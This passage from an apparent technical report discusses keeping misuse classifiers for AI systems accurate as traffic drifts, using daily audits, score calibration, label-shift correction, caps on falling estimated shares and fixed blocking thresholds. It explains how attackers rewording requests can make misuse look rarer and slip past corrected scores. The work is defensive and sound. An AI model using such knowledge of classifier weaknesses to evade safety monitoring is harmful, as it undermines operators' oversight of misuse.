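A small number of real labels made a large difference. In a separate experiment on the same Android dataset, the detector received correct labels for 50 files a month. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 62.5% when the files were chosen at random and 81.3% when they were the ones it classified with the least confidence. Adding pseudo-labels raised the higher score only to 81.7%. An operator of a misuse classifier shouldn't label only uncertain requests, because a well-disguised harmful request may get a confident "benign" score.

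### Correcting scores between audits

Pinterest also has the closest tested example of using audits to correct estimates from unlabelled traffic. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a model's scores into bands and uses the daily labelled sample to estimate the share of each band that belongs to a content category. It multiplies these shares by the amount of unlabelled traffic in each band. In about 300 comparisons with language-model labels, the system's 95% interval contained the labelled estimate 92% of the time.

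This method assumes a fixed calibration curve, not fixed class distributions, so its success doesn't validate label-shift correction. It also seemed to exaggerate the effect of filtering. When Pinterest removed high-scoring posts in two categories, labels showed falls of 19% and 24%, while the score bands showed falls of 27% and 36%. Sampling error could explain the gap, but an operator that blocks requests using the same scores should check for this exaggeration.

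An operator could combine audits with label-shift correction as follows:

1. Draw a score-guided audit sample every day and label it. Pinterest has tested this on posts, though not on requests to an AI system.
2. Pool the labels every few weeks to update the confusion matrix and recalibrate the scores. Pinterest updates its score bands in this way, but using the labels to update a misuse classifier's confusion matrix is a proposal.
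3. Between updates, estimate the mix from unlabelled traffic and correct the scores. Researchers have tested this on images, reviews and other data, but not on a misuse classifier with a drifting mix of harms.
4. Limit how far the estimated share of a harm category can fall without new labels. This is a proposal.
5. Keep the blocking thresholds for the most severe categories independent of the estimated mix. Anthropic already sets some thresholds by flag rate, but combining such thresholds with label-shift correction is a proposal.

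The limit on falling shares is needed because rewording looks like a drop in misuse. If an estimated share can't fall more than 20% below its last audited value, the estimate for cyberattacks in the three-class rewording example would stop at 0.16% instead of falling to 0.1%. The true share is 0.2%. An apparent rise can also be false, but acting on it causes false alarms instead of missed attacks.

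The limit delays the correction when misuse really does fall. If the harmful share drops from 1% to 0.1%, a request that scored 0.30 should drop to 0.04, but it would stay at about 0.25 until new labels arrive. Labeling about 1,000 random requests would be enough to confirm a fall this large, since about ten would be harmful at the old share and about one at the new share. Confirming a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% would take about 10,000.

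The limit has no effect when a rise in attacks offsets a drop in recall, because the estimated share then hardly moves. Only the audit would reveal the problem.

For severe categories, the operator can block any request whose uncorrected score exceeds a fixed threshold, chosen to give an acceptable false-positive rate on benign traffic. Suppose a request scores 0.08, and other attackers reword their requests, which halves the estimated share of attacks. The correction would lower the score to about 0.04, so a rule that blocks scores above 0.05 would let the request through. A fixed threshold below 0.08 on the uncorrected score would still block it. A fixed threshold would also end the cycle in which attackers leave, the operator relaxes its blocking and the attackers return.

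Precision is lower when attacks become rare, which may be acceptable when a single missed request could do great harm. The threshold still misses requests whose new wording gives them low scores, and catching those requires a better classifier.
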